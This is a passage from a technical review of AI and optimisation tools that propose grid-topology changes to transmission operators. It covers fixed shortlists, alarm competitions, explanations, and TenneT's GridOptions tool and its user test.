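Bastianel and colleagues, who use optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, restrict the choice much further, to the original topology and four others. On a standard 118-node test grid, they allowed only two substations to split at a time. They condensed a year of wind and demand into 365 representative combinations, calculated the best topology for each, and kept the four that came up most often. For any hour of the year, the software calculates the generation cost under all five topologies and picks the cheapest.

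In the case with the largest saving, this cut the year's generation costs by 0.147%. Savings look small as a percentage of the whole generation bill because congestion accounts for only part of it, so it is fairer to ask how much of the possible saving is lost by using a very short list. For one pair of substations on a congested grid, a single alternative topology saved 0.048% and four saved 0.089%. For the other pair, the reported savings are 0.046% and 0.117%, though the cost totals printed alongside imply about 0.26% and 0.33%. Choosing among four topologies usually took less than two hours of computing. Calculating the best topology afresh for every hour took more than two days and reduced costs only slightly further.

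All four topologies are unfamiliar to operators at first. They appear often in an optimiser's results, much as the Tutor's actions do in the Teacher's, but operators can learn a set of four. On the congested grid, each topology also tends to suit its own range of conditions, such as high demand with little wind, so engineers could write a simple rule for when to use it. They would first have to complete the N-1 and dynamic safety studies, which Bastianel and colleagues leave to be done.

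### What a restriction costs

Suppose clearing a day's congestion by redispatch alone would cost €50,000. If familiar actions avoid 60% of that cost (€30,000) and the full action set avoids 90% (€45,000), restricting the agent to familiar actions costs €15,000 that day, before accounting for the effort of checking actions.

The value of the full set depends on whether a refusal leaves time to use a familiar action instead. If only redispatch is still possible, and p is the chance that operators accept a proposal, the full set saves €45,000 × p on average. This is more than the familiar actions save only if operators accept more than two proposals in three. If there is still time for a familiar action, the full set saves €30,000 + €15,000 × p on average, less the cost of checking. A €1,500 check then pays for itself even if operators accept only one proposal in ten. The case for restricting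 agents to familiar actions is therefore much stronger in real time than in day-ahead planning.

Figures in euros for real losses are harder to find, but van der Sar and colleagues measured how smaller action sets affect survival. On the 14-substation grid, they tested a reinforcement-learning agent and a greedy program that simulates every available action. The agent in the last column had trained with line attacks.

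| Actions available | Greedy program, episodes completed | Learning agent, episodes completed | Greedy program under line attacks, steps survived | Learning agent under line attacks, steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 100% | 74.6% | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| 133 | 100% | 78.6% | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| 73 | 98% | 53.6% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 19% | 27.0% | 9.9% | 6.9% |

Without attacks, the greedy program did almost as well with 73 actions as with 133, so the shorter list still contained nearly all the actions it needed. The learning agent did 25 percentage points worse with the shorter list. This fits poorly with the argument that short lists make learning easier, although van der Sar and colleagues found that the agent with 73 actions did better under other training settings. With nine actions, both did badly, presumably because the list left out too many useful ones.

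Under attack, the nine-action list performed best for both. Earlier researchers had selected it for robustness, so this may suggest that a few robust actions are more useful than many fragile ones when lines fail. The evidence is weak because no result in those columns shows survival for even a tenth of the time.

### When flow patterns change

The main objection to a fixed list is that it suits the grid it was compiled for. Bastianel and colleagues note that wind and solar power can produce flows well outside operators' past experience. If so, the actions operators know best will become less suitable as congestion worsens.

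Their own results support the objection. The four topologies remained effective over a full year, but that year's data came from the same wind and demand series used to choose them. When they added a large constant load, such as a data centre, the optimiser favoured a different set of topologies. They also tested how much new demand three locations could take before the grid had to cut customers off. The topologies chosen in advance gave no extra room at any of them. Optimising afresh raised the limit by up to 6.7%, but at each location the largest gain came from splitting a pair of substations that was not one of the two original pairs, so a list limited to those pairs would have excluded the best option.

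A TSO can meet this objection by revising the list. Engineers could rerun the search whenever a new line or a large customer connects, or whenever redispatch costs climb on days when no listed action helps. The successor to ExpertOp4Grid can automate part of this, with an option to rebuild its action set from "all known logics" for the grid as it stands on a given date. In the invented example, a one-off study costing €60,000 would pay for itself once the new action had saved €15,000 on each of four days.

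The restriction then applies only in the control room. In the planning office, an agent with the full action set could search for candidates, and engineers could study the ones that keep coming up before operators see them, much as TenneT moved from new proposals every day to a fixed shortlist. Sudden changes remain a problem. If two lines fail on the same afternoon and nothing on the list helps, next month's revision will come too late, and operators will have to fall back on redispatch or judge an unfamiliar action on the spot.

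## Agents that justify a proposal: alarms, forecasts and explanations

A TSO can leave the action set open, instead of restricting the agent to a list, and require the agent to justify every proposal. Operators could then decide whether to order an action they had never seen. Operators also need these justifications to show other people. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022) point out in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* that operators work in a highly regulated industry and must be able to justify what they do. The researchers call for explanations in advance, "especially when proposed actions are unexpected", and afterwards if an action turns out to have been inappropriate.

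### An alarm when confidence is low

The simplest thing an agent can offer is a warning that its own actions may not be enough. RTE and its partners built their 2021 competition, "Learning to run a power network with trust", around this idea. It drew 100 participants and ran entirely in simulation. The organisers kept the 36-substation grid from 2020 and an opponent that disconnected lines, and added a simulated operator. The paper of the same name describes how an agent with low confidence in its actions could send this operator an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid where it expected trouble.

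The simulation represented the operator as a single number, the attention budget. Each alarm used one point, and an agent with less than one point could not send an alarm. The budget recovered by 1.5 points a day up to a maximum of three, so an agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row but then had to wait 16 hours before sending another.

An alarm counted only if a blackout followed between 10 and 60 minutes later. If the blackout came L minutes after the alarm, the agent earned

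100 × (1 − |35 − L| / 25) × F,

where F was 1 if the agent had named the right area and 0.67 if it had not. The organisers chose 35 minutes as the ideal warning because it would give an operator time to study the problem and make an informed decision. By this formula, a warning 45 minutes ahead earns 60 points for the right area and 40 for the wrong one. An agent that kept the grid running all week got the full 100 points, and one that blacked out without a valid alarm lost 200. Alarms made up 30% of the final score and operating performance the other 70%.

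The winner scored 57.45 overall and 51.94 for its alarms, while the runner-up scored 47.63 and 31.17. Both kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. In the eight weeks each lost, the winner sent a valid alarm five times and the runner-up four times. The winner also sent fewer alarms, 0.63 a day against 0.78, and had less than one point left only 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the runner-up. The organisers still judged neither agent trustworthy enough, mainly because their alarms were not precise enough about when and where the grid would fail.

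Better agents may be harder to equip with good alarms, because they fail for less obvious reasons and a simple rule is worse at predicting their failures. The organisers attached one such rule, which sent an alarm when a line was out and another was overloaded, to two very different agents. The rule produced successful alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios with an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 with an agent that simulated many possible remedies. The second agent could fix some of the overloads, so the rule sent needless alarms that used up the alarm budget. Simulating line failures in advance raised the totals to 21 and 13.

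The competition involved no real operators, and its simulated operator never acted, so the agent carried on alone after an alarm. The competition therefore measured how well agents could predict their own blackouts, but not whether a warning would help an operator prevent one. A false alarm also counted against an agent as much as a useful one, whereas real operators would probably lose patience with false alarms much faster than with useful ones.

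### Confident in an action nobody has seen

An unfamiliar action is not necessarily one in which the agent has low confidence, as the winner's method shows. A neural network predicted how actions would affect the spare capacity on each line. The agent used these predictions to search combinations of up to four actions, then simulated the most promising ones. It sent an alarm only if it found nothing that would relieve the overload.

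If the search found four substation changes that no operator had ever combined, and the simulation showed every line within its limit, the agent would make all four without sending an alarm. In a hopeless situation, it would send an alarm even if its next action was a split that operators use every winter.

Confidence and familiarity may overlap a little, because an agent that learns to estimate its own confidence will probably estimate lower confidence in situations that were rare in training. But an action that is routine in the simulator can still be new to operators. Both leading agents in 2021 used actions learned by Baidu's 2020 winner, and the organisers had called some of that winner's action sequences super-human.

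In one January week, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, too early to count, and had no budget left for another. It then made a long series of changes that took the grid far from the reference topology. The organisers thought these changes had no clear direction. An operator relying on alarms would have had no warning while the grid became unrecognisable. The winner got through the same evening with four actions.

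A TSO that wanted warnings about unfamiliar actions would need a separate trigger. Software could compare each proposal with the control room's switching records, or measure how far it would take the grid from the reference topology. Neither check depends on the agent's confidence. The organisers expected agents to "surprise" operators with actions that operators would not normally take, and thought that a successful surprise could become part of operators' experience, but their scoring had no term for surprise.

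### Proposals that come with a forecast

An operator facing an unfamiliar proposal made with high confidence needs to see what it would do to the grid. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, describe two prototypes that show this, one for real-time operation and one for day-ahead planning. The team works at enliteAI, a Vienna company whose agent won the 2022 L2RPN competition. The agent combines reinforcement learning for topology with an optimiser for redispatch.

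The real-time prototype monitors the grid and starts a search when it forecasts that a line will exceed its limit. The agent looks for single actions or sequences that would clear the overload, and the operator gets a ranked list of the best ones in under three seconds. The operator can test each candidate in a load-flow simulation and see whether the grid would remain N-1 secure. No action is carried out on the grid until the operator confirms a choice.

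The day-ahead prototype produces several plans for the same day. A parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the agent prefers topology actions to redispatch. At 0 it uses only redispatch, and at 1 only topology actions. At low values above 0, it takes a topology action only when that is substantially better than redispatch.

Fuxjäger and colleagues tested five settings on about 245 congested days in a simulated grid with 118 substations and no line attacks. The table shows congestion as a percentage of what remained when the agent did nothing, switching relative to the topology-only plan, and redispatch relative to the redispatch-only plan.

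| α | Congestion left | Switching | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (redispatch only) | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.82% | 95.71% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.59% | 20.38% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.61% | 3.35% |
| 1 (topology only) | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

All three mixed settings left less congestion than either remedy alone. Most of the change comes between α = 0.25 and 0.5, where redispatch falls by about 75 percentage points and switching rises by 54. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts redispatch by only another 17 points and raises switching by 28. An operator could hardly guess this from the value of α, so it makes sense to show the finished plans side by side.

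On one difficult summer day, the agent set to 0.5 made a switching change at 8 a.m. and added moderate redispatch from about 9:30. It used about 60% less redispatch than the redispatch-only plan and about 80% less switching than the topology-only plan.

The redispatch figures measure energy, not cost. In the team's earlier simulations on the same grid, adding the topology agent cut redispatch costs by 60% and raised the survival rate from 75% to 82%. The team expects smaller savings in practice, partly because operators may skip topology actions that achieve little.

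The preference parameter handicaps familiar and unfamiliar topology actions equally. However, at a low setting, any topology action left in the plan has a clear advantage over redispatch, which gives operators a better reason to spend time checking it.

Fuxjäger and colleagues tested what happens when forecasts are wrong, and their test offers perhaps the most useful ground for refusing a proposal. They took topology-only plans made for one forecast and ran them under four others. Two raised or lowered all wind power by 10%, and two raised it by 25% in one half of the grid while lowering it by 25% in the other. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small minority made it much worse, with overloads the team calls potentially disastrous. A load flow on the original forecast would not expose most of these. The team was considering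 adding a forecast-error test to the real-time assistant, which would let an operator reject a fragile split without having any experience of it.

Fuxjäger and colleagues report no trial of either prototype with operators. The design leaves the final decision to a person, but nobody measured how often operators would accept the suggestions or how long they would take to check one.

### Explaining one bus split

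Take again the triangle of substations A, B and C, in which A sends 150 MW to B and line A–C is overloaded. Suppose an agent proposes splitting C, and the operators have always run C whole. A useful explanation would answer at least these questions:

| Question | Answer for splitting C | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What would change? | A–C goes on one busbar and C–B on the other, and the coupler opens | The proposal |
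| Does it clear the overload? | Yes. A–C drops from 50 MW to zero, and A–B rises from 100 MW to 150 MW, 94% of its limit | Load flow |
| What if a line then fails? | Losing A–B would black out B | N-1 check |
| What if the forecast is wrong? | A transfer 7% higher than forecast would bring A–B to its limit | Load flows for other forecasts |
| What else would clear the overload? | Producing 30 MW less near A and 30 MW more near B | Load flow |
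| Why did the agent choose it? | Two idle lines earn it a high score | The agent's reward and policy |

On a real grid, operators would also want short-circuit and stability results, and a time for closing the coupler again.

Only the last row is about the agent. The rows above it would be the same if a trainee had proposed the split, and they are enough to show that splitting C is dangerous. A TSO could therefore demand solid evidence for every unfamiliar action without understanding the neural network.

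The agent's reasons still matter, because they can reveal a problem that checks on one proposal would miss. Suppose the agent always chooses the option with the highest score under the 2019 competition's formula, which rewards spare capacity on each line. The operator asks whether it would still split C if A sent only 90 MW, which overloads no line. It would, because splitting C scores about 2.7 and leaving it whole scores about 2.3. The agent would split C at any transfer that A–B could carry, so the overload was not its reason, and the operator should expect the same proposal on days when no line is overloaded.

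Researchers call this kind of what-if question a counterfactual explanation. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, plan to develop such explanations for grid agents, and note that current methods for producing them in reinforcement learning are limited. Their experiments so far cover redispatch on a six-substation grid, without topology actions or operators.

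### When the stated reasons are not the agent's

Another approach is to train a simpler program that people can read. Dmitruka and Freivalds did this in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, using a simulated grid of 14 substations. They recorded which of 219 actions a reinforcement-learning agent chose when at least one line was above 85% of its limit. They then trained a decision tree on these records, which selects an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree has 100 possible endings, few enough for an engineer to read through.

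The tree made the same first choice as the agent in 78.3% of test situations, and its choice was nearly always among the agent's top three. It also kept the grid running for the full three weeks more often, in 59 of 100 episodes compared with 37 for the agent. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the agent's training was incomplete and that the tree acts more consistently.

But the tree and the agent rely on different information. The agent's choices depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree's mainly on which busbar each element was connected to. If the tree is used to explain the agent's actions, the explanations won't reflect how the agent chose them. It seems better to have the tree make the proposals itself, because operators would then see the actual reasons for them, and the tree also performed better than the agent.

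Even the actual reasons for a proposal can be uninformative. The tree's first split depends on which busbar one particular element is on, and its most common action is to reconfigure substation 8. An operator can follow that rule without learning why the reconfiguration should help or whether it is safe. In one simulated episode, the tree's actions briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, so an operator would still need the load-flow and N-1 checks. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not test the tree with operators.

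Explanations in ordinary language might save an operator time, but they too give no information about a failure that nobody simulated. *XRL-LLM* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much each input contributed to an agent's decision and has a language model put the result into words. It deals with voltage control in distribution networks rather than topology.

Evidence that explanations improve decisions is also thin. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which experienced gamers worked with a reinforcement-learning agent. Explanations brought no clear direct improvement, though they may have helped the gamers adapt to the agent's behaviour. The result may not apply to grid operators, but it is a reason to test explanations before relying on them. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects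 Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends measuring how well people complete a task and how long they take. In a control room, that could mean counting the good proposals operators accept and the bad ones they refuse, and timing each decision.

European TSOs are preparing for tests of this kind. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an EU summary of AI4REALNET's progress up to September 2025, lists what-if displays for operators and protocols for measuring trust and workload, but gives no results from operators. The project runs until March 2027. LF Energy's *AINETUS* describes its open-source successor as still at the "sandbox" stage. The successor combines reinforcement-learning agents with tools for explanation and for estimating uncertainty, and RTE, TenneT and enliteAI contribute to it.

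### Evidence on several options instead of one recommendation

All these methods start with an action the software recommends. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that this is the wrong place to start. People given a recommendation tend either to ignore it or to follow it even when it is wrong, and an explanation often makes little difference because they don't engage with it. Typical explanations also give reasons only for the recommended option.

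Miller's alternative, Evaluative AI, leaves the judgement to the person. The software may narrow the options to a few plausible ones, but it does not have to pick one. The person decides which options to examine, and the software gives evidence for and against each. Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible conditions to three. For one of these, it shows which features of the lesion support the diagnosis and which count against it.

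For the triangle, such a tool might present splitting C and its risk to B alongside redispatch and its cost. Operators know redispatch well, so they could compare the unfamiliar split with it. They would also see the case against the split without having to work out what to ask.

A reinforcement-learning agent can supply options for this kind of comparison. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues simulated a near-future day on part of TenneT's 110 kV grid, where seven substations could be reconfigured. Their agent cleared every overload, which a program that optimised each moment separately could not do. It found several solutions, some reconfiguring two substations and others three. Operators could have chosen among these, although none took part in the study.

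Miller's position paper reports no experiment of its own. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes two experiments, neither in a control room, that compared the approach with the usual recommendation and explanation. People who saw evidence for and against each possibility made more accurate decisions and were less likely to follow wrong advice, but they were slightly more likely to reject correct advice.

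Researchers worry about that last effect with unfamiliar topology actions. A TSO might still tolerate this effect, since refusing a good split usually leads to some redispatch, while accepting a bad one could cause a blackout. Participants also paid more attention to the evidence than to their own background knowledge. This should help when operators have no experience of an action, but it could be harmful when they know about a constraint that the simulator leaves out.

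In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, RTE researchers Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) had already warned that operators could come to rely on a persuasive assistant and gradually lose their expertise. They proposed that the assistant report how the grid developed after each action, since operators often get little feedback on what their switching achieved. Such a report would give operators who accepted an unfamiliar split experience they could use the next time. The team did not test this design with operators.

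Evaluative AI takes effort, as Miller acknowledges, and people may not engage with the evidence any more than they did with explanations. Miller recommends it for important decisions that are rare enough to leave time to explore options. Day-ahead planning fits that description much better than a morning on which an agent proposes a new action every 12 minutes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes TenneT's GridOptions tool as an application of Evaluative AI. The tool brought the approach into a working control room, though with an optimiser rather than a reinforcement-learning agent.

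## TenneT's GridOptions tool: from new proposals every day to a fixed shortlist

GridOptions advises TenneT's operators on a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where they can reconfigure nine substations. Transport capacity there is scarce, and requests to connect solar parks have risen sharply because land is relatively cheap. Operators face new flow patterns and have to intervene more often. The tool uses optimisation, not reinforcement learning, so it has no policy to train and calculates its proposals directly from forecasts. Operators helped to design it, and they use it in the control room.

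TenneT's operators assess the next day's grid the evening before, when they can wait about an hour for advice. GridOptions could in principle use that hour to find a new set of strategies every evening. Viebahn and colleagues concluded that this risked overwhelming operators, and TenneT deployed the tool with a fixed shortlist instead.

### How the search works

The software starts with every topology that has at most three open couplers and at least two branches on each busbar of a split substation. It drops any that a single failure would break into separate islands. For the rest, it calculates the line flows for each hour, both with everything in service and after each single failure. An exact calculation would take too long, so the software uses the DC approximation, which ignores losses and voltage differences and reduces the problem to linear equations. For each split or failure, it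 uses a set of factors to calculate the change in flow directly instead of solving the equations again.

The next stage, which the developers call Tetris selection, narrows the results. It first picks the topology that keeps the grid within its limits for the most hours in a row. It then finds the hour with the fewest safe topologies on the list, adds the longest-lasting topology that is safe at that hour, and repeats this step until every hour has enough. If 7 p.m. has one safe topology on the list and every other hour has three, the next pick must be safe at 7 p.m. This method favours topologies that operators could leave in place for hours, but it may discard one that is excellent for a single hour.

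The software then arranges the remaining topologies into strategies. It tries to keep five quantities low:

1. the line loading with everything in service
2. the line loading after a single failure
3. the number of times the topology changes during the day
4. the number of open couplers
5. the amount of switching needed to get from one topology to the next.

The third and fifth differ because one change of topology may involve a single substation or several.

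The software weighs these objectives against one another by building a graph. Each point is a topology at a particular hour, and each link to the following hour has a score, which is a weighted sum of the five quantities. The path with the lowest total score is the best strategy for those weights.

### A three-hour example

Suppose the grid has only two topologies, the reference topology and a split, and the plan covers three hours. Demand peaks in hour two, so the reference topology has penalties of 1, 6 and 1 in hours one, two and three. The split has a penalty of 2 in every hour. The grid starts in the reference topology, and each switch adds a penalty of w.

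| Plan | Total cost | w = 0.5 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never split | 8 | 8 | 8 | **8** |
| Split for hour two, then return | 4 + 2w | **5** | 8 | 12 |
| Split at hour two and stay split | 5 + w | 5.5 | **7** | 9 |
| Split for all three hours | 6 + w | 6.5 | 8 | 10 |

When the switching penalty w is below 1, the best plan is to split for the peak and return straight afterwards. Between 1 and 3, the penalty for returning outweighs the benefit, so the best plan is to split once and stay split. Above 3, it is best never to split.

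With two topologies and three hours, there are eight possible plans. With 1,000 topologies and 24 hours, there would be 10^72. GridOptions avoids listing them all by using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, which keeps only the route with the lowest total to each topology in each hour. With w at 2, for example, the grid can be split in hour two with a total of 5 by switching then, or 6 by switching an hour earlier. Any plan that continues from the second route would have a lower total if it used the first, so the software can discard the second. For 1,000 topologies, that leaves a million links to consider between one hour and the next, or 23 million over the whole day.

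The software draws many random sets of weights and finds several of the best strategies for each set, so operators don't have to choose w or any other weight. It also adds strategies that keep a single topology all day.

This produces far too many strategies for anyone to read, so the software sorts them by the substations they switch, usually into four or five groups. From each group, it keeps the best strategy on each objective, the best on average, and a few with the fewest topology changes. That leaves 20 to 30 strategies, which differ in where they act as well as in their scores.

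Finally, the software runs a full alternating-current load flow on those strategies, including single failures, in the commercial simulator that TenneT already uses in operations. A dashboard shows the results hour by hour beside those for the reference topology. Operators can open the detailed line loadings and see the required switching in substation drawings that look like those in their control system. They compare the options and choose for themselves, in keeping with Evaluative AI.

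### Simple strategies with a useful effect

Viebahn and colleagues reported the first results in December 2024. Relatively simple strategies, involving few changes and few substations, often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. In one case, switching two substations in the morning removed the forecast overloads in all but one time step. The proposals also significantly improved on the strategies operators often considered, though the developers did not publish figures for that comparison.

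A reduction of this size can be enough to remove a slight overload. If a line would reach 115% of its limit after a failure, cutting its loading by a fifth would bring it down to 92%. Cutting it by a tenth would leave it at 103.5%, so operators would still need another remedy.

These results come from the developers themselves and cover the effects the strategies would have on the grid. Viebahn and colleagues do not report how often operators carried out a strategy or how much redispatch TenneT avoided.

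### Why a new set every evening was too much

An unfamiliar strategy takes time to understand even if it is simple, so proposing a new set of strategies every day risked cognitive overload for operators. Three of the tool's five objectives discourage complicated switching, but none of them measures familiarity.

If an operator needs five minutes to understand an unfamiliar strategy, working through 25 new ones would take more than two hours every evening, and much of that effort would be wasted if the next day's set were different. The best strategy can also change abruptly. In the three-hour example with w at 2, splitting once and staying split has the lowest total cost, but never splitting would have the lowest if the reference topology's peak-hour cost fell from 6 to just below 5.

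The other problem was computing time. Calculating the load flows for every topology and running the final check in the commercial simulator caused unacceptably long waits.

TenneT's shortlist dealt with both. The developers ran the search on a large set of past days instead of every evening. Each evening, the tool only has to run the final check on the listed strategies with the new forecast and display the results. They planned to update the list less often, for example monthly, after evaluating new strategies with operators.

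The search remains open, and only what operators see in the control room is restricted. Operators take part in the review, whereas in the competitions developers used simulation to choose the actions on their agents' lists. Viebahn and colleagues do not report how many strategies were on the list or how many the operators rejected.

### What a fixed list gives up

A fixed shortlist may not include the best strategy for a given day. This matters more if the peak moves to a different hour, because TenneT's definition of a strategy includes the hour of each change, so a fixed strategy could switch at the wrong time.

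In the three-hour example, let w be 0.5, and suppose that on another day the peak comes in hour three, so the reference topology's hourly costs are 1, 1 and 6. The strategy "split for hour two, then return" had a total cost of 5 on the original day. Its total is now 10, which is worse than the 8 from doing nothing. Splitting for all three hours has a total cost of 6.5 on both days, which is higher than the best plan for either day (5 and 4.5) but lower than doing nothing. A fixed list should therefore favour topologies that work for long periods, as Tetris selection already does. The evening check would also reveal a badly timed strategy before anyone used it.

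In simulations by Bastianel and colleagues, optimising the topology every hour cut costs only slightly more than choosing among four topologies, which suggests that the loss from a shortlist can be small. They left hourly optimisation out of their reported results, partly because they considered such frequent changes impractical for the people running the grid. Viebahn and colleagues give no comparable figures for TenneT, where new solar parks could make a shortlist based on past days go out of date faster.

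A nightly search would not have helped with every problem either. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes an overload observed in TenneT's control room. The forecast had shown no congestion, but the loading on one branch rose to 110% and then 120%. A senior operator used the map to find two ways of rerouting the power and tested both in the control system, but neither reduced the loading enough. The operator then isolated a section of the grid, which cleared the overload but gave up N-1 security, and arranged redispatch to replace this temporary fix. The cause turned out to be a plant that had declared no production but was generating 70 MW.

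A strategy based on the evening forecast would have addressed that overload only by luck. But an operator who already knew a dozen good splits in the area would have had more than two ideas to test.

### How a new action can become familiar

When a strategy stays on the list for a month, operators can study the switching once, during the review, and then see each evening how it would perform under a different forecast. After a few weeks, they may know, for example, that it helps on sunny days with little demand but does nothing on windy nights. With a new set of strategies every day, they would have to start learning again each time.

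Some indirect evidence suggests that operators get to know the tool's switching actions. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) observed that operators sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew what to switch. However, they may have known those actions before the tool proposed them.

An operator could learn from the forecasts that a split relieves a certain line, but would have to use the split to learn whether the switching goes smoothly and the real flows match the calculated ones. The published accounts of GridOptions do not describe any routine for reporting these results to operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include a member of TenneT's staff, acknowledge that the current version does not directly address learning or trust. They suggest letting operators enter their own plans to compare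 with the tool's, and alerting operators when the tool recommends an action they have not seen before.

With a fixed list, that alert would be useful mainly just after an update. It would matter much more if TenneT went back to generating strategies every day, because it would let operators give the unfamiliar ones more time.

### An exact search in 2026

Groeneveld and colleagues have since removed one weakness of the original method. Because GridOptions combines its objectives in a weighted sum, it can miss a sensible compromise however many weights it samples. Suppose the split in the three-hour example has a loading cost of 3.5 in hour three instead of 2. Splitting once and staying split then has a weighted sum of 6.5 + w. This is lower than the sum for never splitting only if w is below 1.5, and lower than the sum for returning to the reference topology only if w is above 2.5. No value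 of w satisfies both conditions, so the plan never ranks first, even though it has the lowest loading cost of any plan with one switch. GridOptions may still keep such a plan as a runner-up, since it retains several strategies for each set of weights.

Groeneveld and colleagues don't use weights. They look for every Pareto-optimal plan, meaning one that no other plan can match on all objectives and beat on at least one. To make this feasible, they treat consecutive hours with the same topology as a single block. A day has 300 possible blocks, so the software can calculate the lowest loading for each one in advance. It then goes through the possible switching times, the blocks that could use the reference topology, and the limits on open couplers. With up to five switches and three open couplers, there are about 3.3 million combinations by their formula, compared with about 10^106 possible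 plans on the day they studied if the topology were chosen separately for each hour.

They minimise four quantities, which they say TenneT identified while developing GridOptions. Compared with the five in the 2024 account, the new method leaves out the loading with everything in service and the amount of switching between topologies, and adds the number of hours away from the reference topology. The amount of switching still matters to TenneT, but it depends on pairs of topologies, so the block method can't calculate it for each block separately.

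The added objective accounts for operators' preference for closed couplers, but the results show that satisfying this preference can mean higher line loading. Groeneveld and colleagues used operational data from one very congested day on part of TenneT's grid. Under the reference topology, the worst line loading after a single failure was at least 100% in every hour and peaked at 144% in the hour from 6 a.m. Any plan that used this topology for even one hour therefore failed to bring the day's maximum below 100%. One plan that never used it kept the maximum to about 80%, with five topology changes and up to three open couplers. Other plans stayed below 100% with only one change, or with no more than two couplers open.

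Operators might not apply the 100% limit so strictly. Koster reports that they sometimes temporarily accept line loadings of 100–120% after a single failure, knowing the risk. On the day in question, the reference topology exceeded 120% in only seven of the 24 hours. An operator willing to accept that risk for longer could use a split for the worst periods and the reference topology for the rest. The four objectives allow such a plan because time away from the reference topology can be traded against line loading.

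The method found every trade-off in less than three minutes, not counting the substantial load-flow calculations done beforehand. It found 83 distinct trade-offs and almost 164 million plans that achieve them. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of plans by recombining and altering them, found only nine of the 83 in its best configuration, and none of its plans brought the maximum loading below 100%.

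Each trade-off has an average of about two million plans, far more than operators could study. Plans with the same trade-off are equally good on all four objectives, so software could pick the one closest to what operators have used before. Groeneveld and colleagues do not discuss this option. Some trade-offs may have only a few plans, none of them familiar, but it would be worth checking for a familiar plan before asking operators to learn something new.

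The results come from a single day and rely on a perfect forecast and the DC approximation, so a plan that looks safe could still fail a full load-flow check. Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare the method with GridOptions or test it with operators. They suggest training an agent to imitate the method's choices, which could make such plans available in near real time.

### Is the shortlist still in use?

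It is unclear whether TenneT still uses the fixed shortlist. The 2025 user study describes eight senior operators as the tool's users and reports that most of their clicks select views of "pre-determined data". Such data could be a fixed list or strategies that the software had generated earlier the same evening. In October 2025, Koster described GridOptions as being at an early stage of development and said that operators consult it to compare its options with their own judgement. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) confirms that TenneT has deployed the tool but does not mention the shortlist. Groeneveld and colleagues do not mention it either, and summarise only the original search.

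Slow progress would not be unusual. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 review by NESO, which runs Britain's transmission system, found topology tools at least partly in operation at 13 TSOs. NESO judged that these tools were still used only in test environments or for limited control-room support.

Computing time is becoming a weaker reason for keeping a fixed list. DataCentreNews UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that a new platform has made TenneT's standard security calculations at least ten times faster, although the article does not say whether GridOptions runs on it. Westerbeck and colleagues are aiming for a complete topology search in under 15 minutes on two other European grids. But operators would still need just as long to understand a strategy, so the original problem would return if TenneT used the faster computing to go back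 to a new set every evening.

It could instead use the extra speed to let operators shape the proposals. At present, an operator who likes one split in a strategy but distrusts another can't safely drop the second, because the optimiser chose them to work together. Koster and colleagues propose an interface, still only a design, in which the operator would fix the configuration of one substation and the software would optimise the others around it. An operator could start from a familiar split and add one change at a time, with a fresh N-1 check after each. Operators' comments on individual topologies could also feed into the monthly review. Researchers from Elia Group and TenneT collected such comments for *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026) by asking operators whether they would switch to a proposed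 topology and, if not, why.

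## How operators have responded, and whether they learn from proposals

Researchers have published much more about the topologies software can find than about what operators do with them. A 2025 user test and a day of observation, both at TenneT, show how operators use tools and how they judge their own ideas. A 2022 American experiment recorded why an experienced engineer doubted a tool's advice. None of these studies involved a reinforcement-learning agent or compared responses to familiar and unfamiliar actions.

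### The GridOptions user test

Viebahn and colleagues tested GridOptions, TenneT's optimisation tool, with all eight senior operators who use it. In separate control-room sessions, each operator filled in a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks. Nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and the other two needed help more often.

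Three of the eight returned for a second session, in which the researchers recorded them carrying out a few broader tasks. The three then rated the tool's usability and their own workload. The researchers chose two of them for their excellent results in the first session, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not distort the ratings, and the third, who had done less well, as a check.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators | What it covers |
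|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 | Confidence in AI tools generally, and willingness to use them daily |
| Task success | 90 | 8 | Whether operators could find and read what they needed |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 | How easy the tool felt to use |
| Workload | 0.0 | 3 | Effort, time pressure, frustration and similar burdens (lower is better) |

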